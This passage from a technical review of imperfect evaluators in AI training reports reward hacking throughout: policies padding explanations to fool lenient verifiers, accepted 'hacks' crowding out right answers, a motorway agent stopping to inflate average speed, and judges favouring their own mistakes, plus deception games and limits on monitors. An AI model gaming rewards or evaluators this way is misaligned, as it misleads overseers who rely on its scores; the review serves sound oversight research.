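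That argument doesn't work for random errors. Suppose an evaluator returns 1 or 0, passes a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. Right answers get an average reward of 1 − b and wrong ones get a, so the advantage of being right is 1 − a − b. A 20% rate of either error alone cuts this advantage from 1 to 0.8. Any asymmetry between the two kinds of error in their effect on average reward must come from systematic errors, which the policy can learn to exploit.

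Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this in a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model with 4 billion parameters has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible. The program can determine which features mattered by trying all 124,416 combinations. The true reward combines the share of cited features that mattered with the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cited. Points are deducted for excessive length or a wrong decision.

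They trained the model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and seven kinds of degraded verifier, while the exact one scored every output. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The table gives its score after training on 96 cases from rule sets not used in training. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier used in training | Flaw | True score afterwards |
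|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Some features count as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Random errors about which features the model cited | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | As above | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | As above | 0.641 |
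| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant reasons | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited reasons are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |

The recall and sufficiency verifiers overrate explanations that cite too many features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Padding is easy to learn because each extra feature can raise the score a little. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that policies exploit a verifier when it overrates behaviour they can reach, and that the verifier's particular formula is incidental.

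The decision-only verifier failed in a different way. It gave nearly every explanation full marks because almost all of them contained the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. An evaluator can score many outputs wrongly without harm if it ranks them correctly. The verifier with outdated rules scored the model far too low, with averages of 0.62 and 0.46 near the end of training, but it still ranked explanations nearly correctly, and the model did about as well as with the exact verifier.

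To compare the two directions of error, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and multiplied this by the share of training steps that taught the model anything. For the same value of this product, verifiers whose scores were too high on average lowered the true score 2.3 times as much as those whose scores were too low. When they repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, the ratio was 3.2, but the 95% interval was 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier also did much less harm in the repeated experiment, at 0.017 to 0.096 points compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain why.

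This gives some support to the claim that false acceptances do more damage, but less than the ratio suggests. With 15% or 30% noise the model ended at 0.641 to 0.678, about as low as with the sufficiency verifier. Those noisy verifiers score too low on average, but they err in both directions. Their errors are also random, while those of the recall and sufficiency verifiers are systematic, so the comparison partly measures that difference. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances on school mathematics.

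If developers must choose, Arunkumar and colleagues advise making a verifier too strict rather than too lenient. That seems sensible for systematic errors, provided the strict verifier still ranks outputs well and accepts some good ones, but it doesn't justify tolerating noise.

### When hacks crowd out right answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, isolate the effect of false acceptances in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automated verifier passes or fails each answer. Their verifier stays fixed during training and accepts every right answer, but it also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those are hacks, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Training raises p regardless of q. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, measured performance improves,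 but the share of right answers falls from 40% to 36%.

They derive a condition for q to grow at a given moment. Let g, h and r be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of right answers, hacks and rejected answers fastest. The hacked share grows if

(h − g) · (g − r) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so this bias gets stronger as that share grows. The first term, leakage, is positive if changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks.

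In the simplest case, a policy has three possible outputs, one of each kind, and a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so hacks' share of accepted answers grows only if it is already more than half. In a real network, the same parameters affect many outputs, and the share can grow even when it starts below half. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness rose when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

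They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only part of each answer. The prompts contained a hint that would pass the check without being right, and the model initially gave right answers and hacks equally often. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of them were right. This is an extreme result from a setting built to produce hacks, but the verifier's score alone would have looked like near-total success.

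No analysis of the verifier's scores could have revealed that some accepted answers were hacks. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same prompts, verifier and starting model. Every accepted answer is right in the first case, but some are hacks in the second. Training depends only on the scores, so it produces the same record in both cases, and a monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in each.

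Reducing hacks is limited in the same way. Suppose an adjustment to training that is based only on the record makes hacks less common without making right answers less common. If we swap the labels on the accepted answers, so that hacks become right answers and right answers become hacks, the record is unchanged. The adjustment is therefore unchanged too, but it now makes right answers less common. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it uses only the policy and the verifier. The hacked share may still happen to fall, as it does in the three-output case when q is below one half, but we cannot tell from the record that it is falling.

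This rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling of the accepted answers. A developer who has reason to think hacks look unusual can still use that assumption, as Yu and colleagues did when they picked the most typical answer, but it is extra information about which answers are right. Moya and colleagues get such information from audits, which determine whether individual accepted answers are correct. They adjust each update to make the audited hacks less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance, so any reduction in hacks becomes a gain in right answers. Their proof requires the audits to include every hack the policy produces, but in the digit experiment, auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised correctness on test prompts to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

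Audits also weaken the case for covering every failure in advance, because a hack becomes easier to find as training makes it more common. Once it makes up 1% of accepted answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it. Audits only work if the auditor can recognise the hack. A program can do that for the digit task, but an auditor checking an essay or a security review may miss the same failures as the evaluator.

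## Do gains in capability help the generator more than its evaluator?

A new language model is usually better than its predecessor at both generating and judging, so whether evaluators keep pace depends on which ability improves more. A long training run against a fixed reward model improves only the generator, while replacing an old judge with a newer one improves only the evaluator. Both improve when each new judge is built from the latest generator. The evidence differs between these three cases.

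### Changing one side at a time

Song and colleagues had four Qwen-2 models grade their own and one another's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each row of the table is a generator and each column a judge, with sizes in billions of parameters (B). Each entry is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from keeping only the answers that the judge marked highly after explaining its reasoning.

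| Generator | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

With the 72B judge, the gain from filtering falls from 21.6 points for the smallest generator to 2.3 for the largest. With the 0.5B judge, it falls from 0.6 to −3.1, so filtering by the smallest judge makes the largest model's answers worse. A larger judge helps every generator, most of all the smallest. When each model judges itself, the gains are 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3, from the smallest model to the largest, so beyond the smallest size, enlarging the generator and judge together changes the gain little.

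The pattern is weaker in the Llama-2 family. The 70B judge added 4.5 points for a 7B generator, 5.0 for a 13B and 3.4 for a 70B. When each model judged its own outputs, the gain grew with size, from 0.25 points at 7B to 1.0 at 13B and 3.4 at 70B.

Song and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to strong generators' mistakes being harder to detect. But a better generator also leaves fewer wrong answers to remove, so the gain would shrink even if its mistakes were just as easy to catch. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever generator produced them. If 40% of a generator's answers are right, keeping only the accepted answers raises this to 60%, a gain of 20 points. If 90% are right, the same filtering raises this to 95.3%, a gain of 5.3 points.

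The relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement, overcorrects for this. In the same example, it is 33% for the weaker generator and 53% for the stronger one, although the judge's error rates are the same for both. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap rose steadily as models grew, which could therefore partly reflect more accurate generation instead of better judging.

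### Wrong answers from stronger generators

The error-detection rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only on wrong answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Variation in Verification* for 15 models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems. Each also judged eight sampled answers per problem from every generator, reasoning about each answer before giving a yes-or-no verdict without the answer key. To compare generators fairly, they calculated error detection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

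On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Nearly every judge showed a similar decline in all three subject areas. Judges also accepted right answers slightly more often when they came from stronger generators. If half of a generator's answers are right and the judge accepts all of those, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 76% when the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers, but only to 55% when it rejects 17%.

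Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to stronger generators making different kinds of mistakes. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. A strong generator might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. When a separate model searched the solutions for surface errors such as contradictions, it found fewer in the stronger generators' solutions. This fits the explanation, but other differences between the generators, such as length and style, could also account for the decline.

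Leniency could also explain part of the decline. A judge that trusts polished writing will accept more of a strong generator's answers, both right and wrong. A stricter threshold might reverse some of the decline, but we can't tell how much from yes-or-no verdicts. Faulty answer keys would exaggerate the decline too. If the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a judge that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Such cases are more common in a sample limited to problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

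On harder problems, by contrast, judges accepted right answers less often, but their detection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. Judges often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, so on a hard problem they may reject a right answer because their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues examined false rejections on hard problems and found that the judge had made a mistake solving the problem in 39% of them.

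On average, models that solved more problems were also better judges. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, however, the average of the rates at which judges accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard knowledge and reasoning problems, this average did not improve.

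Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for mathematics answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generator got stronger, because both judges missed more of the generator's mistakes. With strong generators, neither judge added more than about 10 points. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the strongest judge in this comparison, so a judge far ahead of all the generators might still have caught more mistakes.

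A weaker generator can nearly match a stronger one when the same evaluator filters both models' answers. On 181 mathematics problems that models solved 70–80% of the time, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

### Grading olympiad proofs

Human graders remove most of the doubt about answer keys. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025. Most of the problems were open-ended, with no short answer to check against a key. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps. They marked 780 steps as wrong because they contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

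The researchers then tested 29 evaluators on the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 86.5% across right and wrong steps. Weaker evaluators failed mainly by passing nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of each evaluator's two rates, and together these determine the rates themselves:

| Evaluator | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
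|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

A typical error by a weaker evaluator was to accept an incomplete argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an identity held in general but proved it only at a single point. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open evaluator, passed the step without mentioning the gap.

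Scores on older benchmarks would have given a false impression of progress. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, which uses harder problems and stronger generators. Because the problems and generators both differ, we can't attribute the drop to the generators alone.

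The effect of the generator is clearer within Hard2Verify, where the three generators also acted as judges. All three were best at catching mistakes in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. But a stronger generator's mistakes weren't always harder to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most mistakes in Gemini's solutions, although GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were entirely right.

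Pandit and colleagues also found that when each of the three models graded its own solutions, it nearly always graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They suggest from this that an evaluator may not need to be as powerful as the generator. However, a judge that calls every step right will grade exactly as many steps correctly as the generator wrote correctly. A judge does better than this if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects right ones. Like a positive self-judging gap, this result is therefore little help in judging whether a weaker evaluator would be good enough.

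### Mistakes in common

Gemini's difficulty with its own solutions may reflect a wider tendency of models to approve mistakes that they would make themselves.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each generator's mistakes were to all the judges, every model was more likely to accept its own mistakes, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts half of other models' mistakes, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means it accepts about 90%.

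Hiding the answer from the judge didn't solve the problem. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated it or were compatible with it. So the models seem to approve their own mistakes largely because they would make them again, and less because they favour their own writing. When each model revised its answers over five rounds using its own verdicts, the models corrected at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers on any dataset.

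Jin and colleagues give good evidence that models favour their own mistakes, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks or larger models. Medical images are an unusually hard test. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers overall, and in a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions than on medical ones.

Using a different model as the judge avoids this effect, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate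 models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even after adjusting for company.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The marks were too high for models less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as right answers. They were too low for more accurate models, because the judge marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A judge that reads a generator's reasoning might change its answer in such cases, which could be why Zhou and colleagues' judges accepted slightly more right answers from stronger generators.

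Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models.

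Goel and colleagues also tested whether this similarity affects judging. Nine models judged answers from 39 models without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

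Some of the apparent convergence might come from the questions. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, which may contain one especially tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which makes this explanation less likely. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because two models that both answer correctly would appear to share a mistake. Both teams measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions, so the strength of the trend for proofs or essays is unknown.

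If the trend is real, it can cancel the benefit of improving both the generator and the judge. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it would have made the same mistake. If the generator is wrong 20% of the time and the judge shares 30% of its mistakes, 6% of outputs are undetected mistakes. A new generation of models halves the error rate to 10%, but the new judge shares 60% of the new generator's mistakes. Undetected mistakes still make up 6% of outputs, even though both models are more accurate.

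A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated measurements gives their value in independent measurements as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21)

Ten such judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, ignoring shared errors made one system look significantly better than the other when the evidence didn't support this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge outperformed the panel because the other judges' votes were weaker and largely redundant.

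The errors of more capable judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of judge that score writing against a list of criteria. Their errors were correlated, even when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier models.

### Deceiving and detecting in games

The generators in these experiments were trying to answer correctly, and their mistakes misled judges only by accident. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested generators instructed to win against their evaluators, to see how quickly skill in each role rises with a model's general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. They measured skill in each game by giving every model two Elo ratings, one as the evaluator and one as its opponent. A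 player rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of winning.

In Mafia, one of six players secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates a villager each night. By day the players discuss who the Mafia member might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' ratings rose faster. If each point of general ability added half a point to the Mafia's rating and one point to the villagers', a 200-point gain in general ability on both sides would raise the villagers' rating by 100 points relative to the Mafia's. If the two sides had been evenly matched before, the villagers would then win 64% of games.

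In debate, models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. Engels and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. They expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because the debaters oppose each other. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ratings in both roles were mostly flat.

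These results favour the evaluator, but the games give it help that a reward model usually lacks. Five villagers can compare suspicions about one opponent, and a debate judge hears each debater point out flaws in the other's argument. Engels and colleagues tested only one setup of Mafia and note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The models also played by following instructions, with no training that rewarded them for fooling a particular judge.

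### Training against weak and strong evaluators

Early experiments disagreed about whether more capable policies exploit a flawed reward more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in simulated environments, and made some more capable with, for example, larger networks or more training. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and behaviour sometimes changed abruptly as capability increased.

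In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The proxy was the average speed of all the cars, while the true goal was to shorten their journeys. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, but those with larger networks learned to stop before merging, which kept the other cars moving quickly and left their own car stuck.

In Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiments, by contrast, the peak hardly moved with policy size. The larger policy (6 billion parameters, compared with 1.2 billion) started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the difference between proxy and gold scores was similar for both policies. The two findings are compatible if capability matters mainly when it makes a new exploit possible. Small networks didn't find the strategy of stopping the car, while both of Gao and colleagues' policies may already have been able to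 produce the outputs that the proxy overrated.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied both the evaluator and the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. During training, either a weak evaluator (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which criteria each answer met. The researchers checked both evaluators against a panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers the policy gave before this training, the weak evaluator agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong evaluator agreed on 92% of both.

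This difference had a large effect during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained against the weak evaluator peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained against the strong evaluator kept improving until the end of training, reaching 0.316. The weak evaluator's own scores didn't reveal the decline, since they kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

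Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria the training evaluator had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak evaluator, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong evaluator, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

This measure can rise without any increase in exploitation, because when a policy stops making real improvements, random errors make up a larger share of what the evaluator newly credits. But random errors alone would not explain the decline on HealthBench, so the policy probably did learn something harmful from the weak evaluator.

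Larger policies did not exploit the weak evaluator more. On medical questions, policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started at about 39%, and the share rose by about 25 points for all three sizes. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding, although the three policies belong to the same model family. A bigger jump in ability might make new exploits possible, as it did for the motorway agents.

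The strong evaluator wrongly credited about a seventh as many criteria as the weaker one, but it made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or discussed the right topic without making the specific point. A stronger evaluator of this type therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

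A stronger evaluator also could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the policy trained against the strong evaluator to the original model, but judges without rubrics preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Detecting text written by AI

A generator's success can also make its evaluator's task impossible. A detector of AI-written text relies on differences between a model's writing and people's. If a model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could tell their writing apart.

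Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), prove a limit on such detectors. Let TV be the total variation distance between AI and human text, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random AI text above a random human one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. For every detector,

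AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.595, barely better than guessing.

The proof is short. At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set, so the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. A detector that flags a share x of human texts therefore flags at most a share x + TV of AI texts, capped at 1. AUROC is the average share of AI texts flagged as x goes from 0 to 1, so it is at most the average of this capped sum, which is the expression on the right.

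Chakraborty and colleagues, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), reply that detection becomes possible again with many samples. If TV = 0.1, there is some set of texts that AI produces ten percentage points more often than people do. Given 1,000 independent texts from a single source, a detector that knows this set can count how many fall in it and identify the source as AI or human, with an error rate below 1% either way. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many. The method works for any TV above zero, but it doesn't help with a single essay or with a collection in which each text may have a different source.

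A judge of answers is in a better position, because a wrong proof stays wrong however well the generator writes. But the same limit applies if the judge relies only on surface features, where TV now measures the distance between right and wrong answers on those features. As a generator's wrong answers come to read like its right ones, that distance shrinks and the best AUROC the judge can reach falls. More capability helps this judge only if it lets the judge check something else, such as whether a theorem's conditions hold.

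## Can retraining the evaluator alongside the generator keep it accurate?

A reward model trained on an older generator's outputs may misjudge those of the current one. Several experiments suggest that continually retraining the reward model as the generator changes helps, but how much it can help depends on who or what labels the new outputs.

### Where new information enters

Co-training repeats four steps:

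1. Sample outputs from the current generator.
2. Label each one good or bad, or give it a mark.
3. Update the evaluator on the labelled outputs.
4. Train the generator against the updated evaluator for a while, then return to step 1.

Only the second step can add information about true quality. Suppose a developer saves money by using the evaluator's verdicts as labels. In the earlier best-of-n example, the evaluator gave 0.99 to wrong solutions that contained an odd phrase. It would label those solutions correct, and the update would make it more confident in the same mistake. The evaluator's verdict depends only on the evaluator and the output, so it adds no information about quality beyond what those two already contain. Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models had approved themselves, and the gain from self-judging nearly disappeared within two or three rounds.

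Outside labels, like the audits described earlier, are more likely to reveal a mistake as training makes it more common. Suppose one output in 10,000 falls in a blind spot of the evaluator. A random sample of 200 outputs has only a 2% chance of including one. If the generator then trains until its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.1, the share of blind-spot outputs can rise to at most 2.3%, at which point a sample of 200 has a 99% chance of including one. A divergence of 1 would let the share reach about 16% before any outputs were labelled. Frequent small updates therefore make it possible to catch a mistake before it does much damage, but they require labels more often.

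Retraining can have diminishing returns even with human labels. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues studied reward models retrained repeatedly on updated human feedback. Retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before, and the benefit depended on how the developers carried data over between rounds. The survey also cites URPO, a method that trains one model as both policy and judge. Using only rewards the model generated itself often failed to produce a reliable judge, and human preference data was still necessary.

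### Generative adversarial networks

The original case of an evaluator and a generator training together is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator turns random numbers into, say, images. A discriminator looks at an image x and estimates the probability D(x) that it came from a collection of real ones. The discriminator trains to maximise

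average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

and the generator trains to minimise it.

Let p(x) be how often an image appears among the real ones and g(x) how often the generator produces it. If the discriminator gives that image a score of D, the image contributes p log D + g log(1 − D) to the total, which is largest when D = p/(p + g). If half the real images are cats and half are dogs, but the generator produces cats 90% of the time, the best discriminator gives a cat 0.36 and a dog 0.83. The generator can then do better by producing more dogs.

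With the best D, the total is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only if they are identical. The generator therefore minimizes the total by matching the real distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training reaches this point if both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator is optimal at every step, and each update adjusts the generator's distribution directly.

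Real discriminators have limited capacity. Arora and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets*, consider a generator that only ever produces images from a fixed list, drawn at random from the real distribution. If the discriminator has p parameters, a list of roughly

p log p / ε²

images is enough to keep its average output on generated images within ε of its average on real ones. For any one discriminator, the average over a random list is very likely to be close to the average over all real images, and the chance of a large difference shrinks exponentially as the list grows. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of discriminators that differ noticeably, so a long enough list fools all of them at once. Giving the discriminator more real images to train on doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

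With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a list of about 1.4 billion images, ignoring constants, which is a tiny fraction of what a camera could capture. The theorem proves that such a generator exists, not that training will find it. Still, it means that a discriminator's failure to tell the two sources apart does not prove that they match. Similarly, if some failures are too subtle for any network of a learned evaluator's size to detect, co-training would stop making progress while those failures remained.

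Unlike most evaluators, the discriminator in a GAN also gets labels that are automatic and always correct, because the training program tracks which images came from the real collection. Nobody has a similar collection of correct solutions to unsolved problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that co-training needs either outside preference data or a contest in which the evaluator adapts to the policy's exploits. But the contest in a GAN works because real examples provide correct labels, so a contest alone seems unlikely to replace outside information.

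### A verifier for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* began with human labels and gradually stopped using them. A language model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then give a mark, and its reward was one minus the absolute difference between its mark and the mathematicians'.

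The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark and citing faults that weren't there. The developers therefore had mathematicians mark the verifier's critiques as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark for its critique. The meta-verifier's average mark for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the verifier had just been trained to raise the meta-verifier's marks, so the increase may overstate how much the critiques improved.

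The proof writer had a related weakness. When the developers prompted it to write and assess a proof together, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. They changed its reward so that 76% depended on the verifier's mark for the proof and 24% on the writer's self-assessment. The self-assessment part is high if the writer's mark for its own proof matches the verifier's and its critique is sound. The table gives the total reward when the critique gets full marks.

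| Verifier's mark for the proof | Writer's mark for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The writer gets some reward for admitting a failure, but much less than for a good proof, so it does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it answers. However, this scheme rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. If the writer marks itself down for a real flaw that the verifier missed, its reward falls from 1.00 to about 0.76.

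As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and people took longer to label new proofs. The developers replaced the human labelers with extra computation. The verifier wrote many independent analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked the report several times, and a majority of those checks had to confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received 1. The developers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. The developers checked some of these labels and say they agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

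The verifier can learn from these labels even though they come from the system's own models. Suppose one analysis finds a certain flaw 20% of the time. At least one of sixteen independent analyses will then find it 97% of the time, so the verifier can learn to catch in one attempt what used to take many. The procedure also relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it, an asymmetry Christiano pointed out for security holes. The developers add that language models need fewer examples to learn to confirm faults. The new information therefore comes from computation and from the human marks used to train the meta-verifier. But if none of the analyses can find the flaw in a faulty proof, the procedure labels the proof as perfect, and the next update teaches the verifier to accept it.

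The final model did very well. For each contest problem, it kept a pool of candidate proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each and refined the best ones, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then marked the top proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
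| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof.

Those marks are good evidence that the verifier was still useful under heavy selection, because we would expect its mistakes to collect in the proofs that pass 64 analyses. However, the developers chose the mathematicians, and the contests' official markers were not involved. Other results were less well checked. The model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of the developers' own problems, but the judge was the developers' final verifier, and the model had trained against versions of it while its competitors had not. The same verifier also measured the gains from repeated refinement on 31 olympiad shortlist problems. The developers did not run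 the loop with the first verifier left unchanged, so we can't tell from the contest results how much of the success came from retraining it.

### Freezing the verifier

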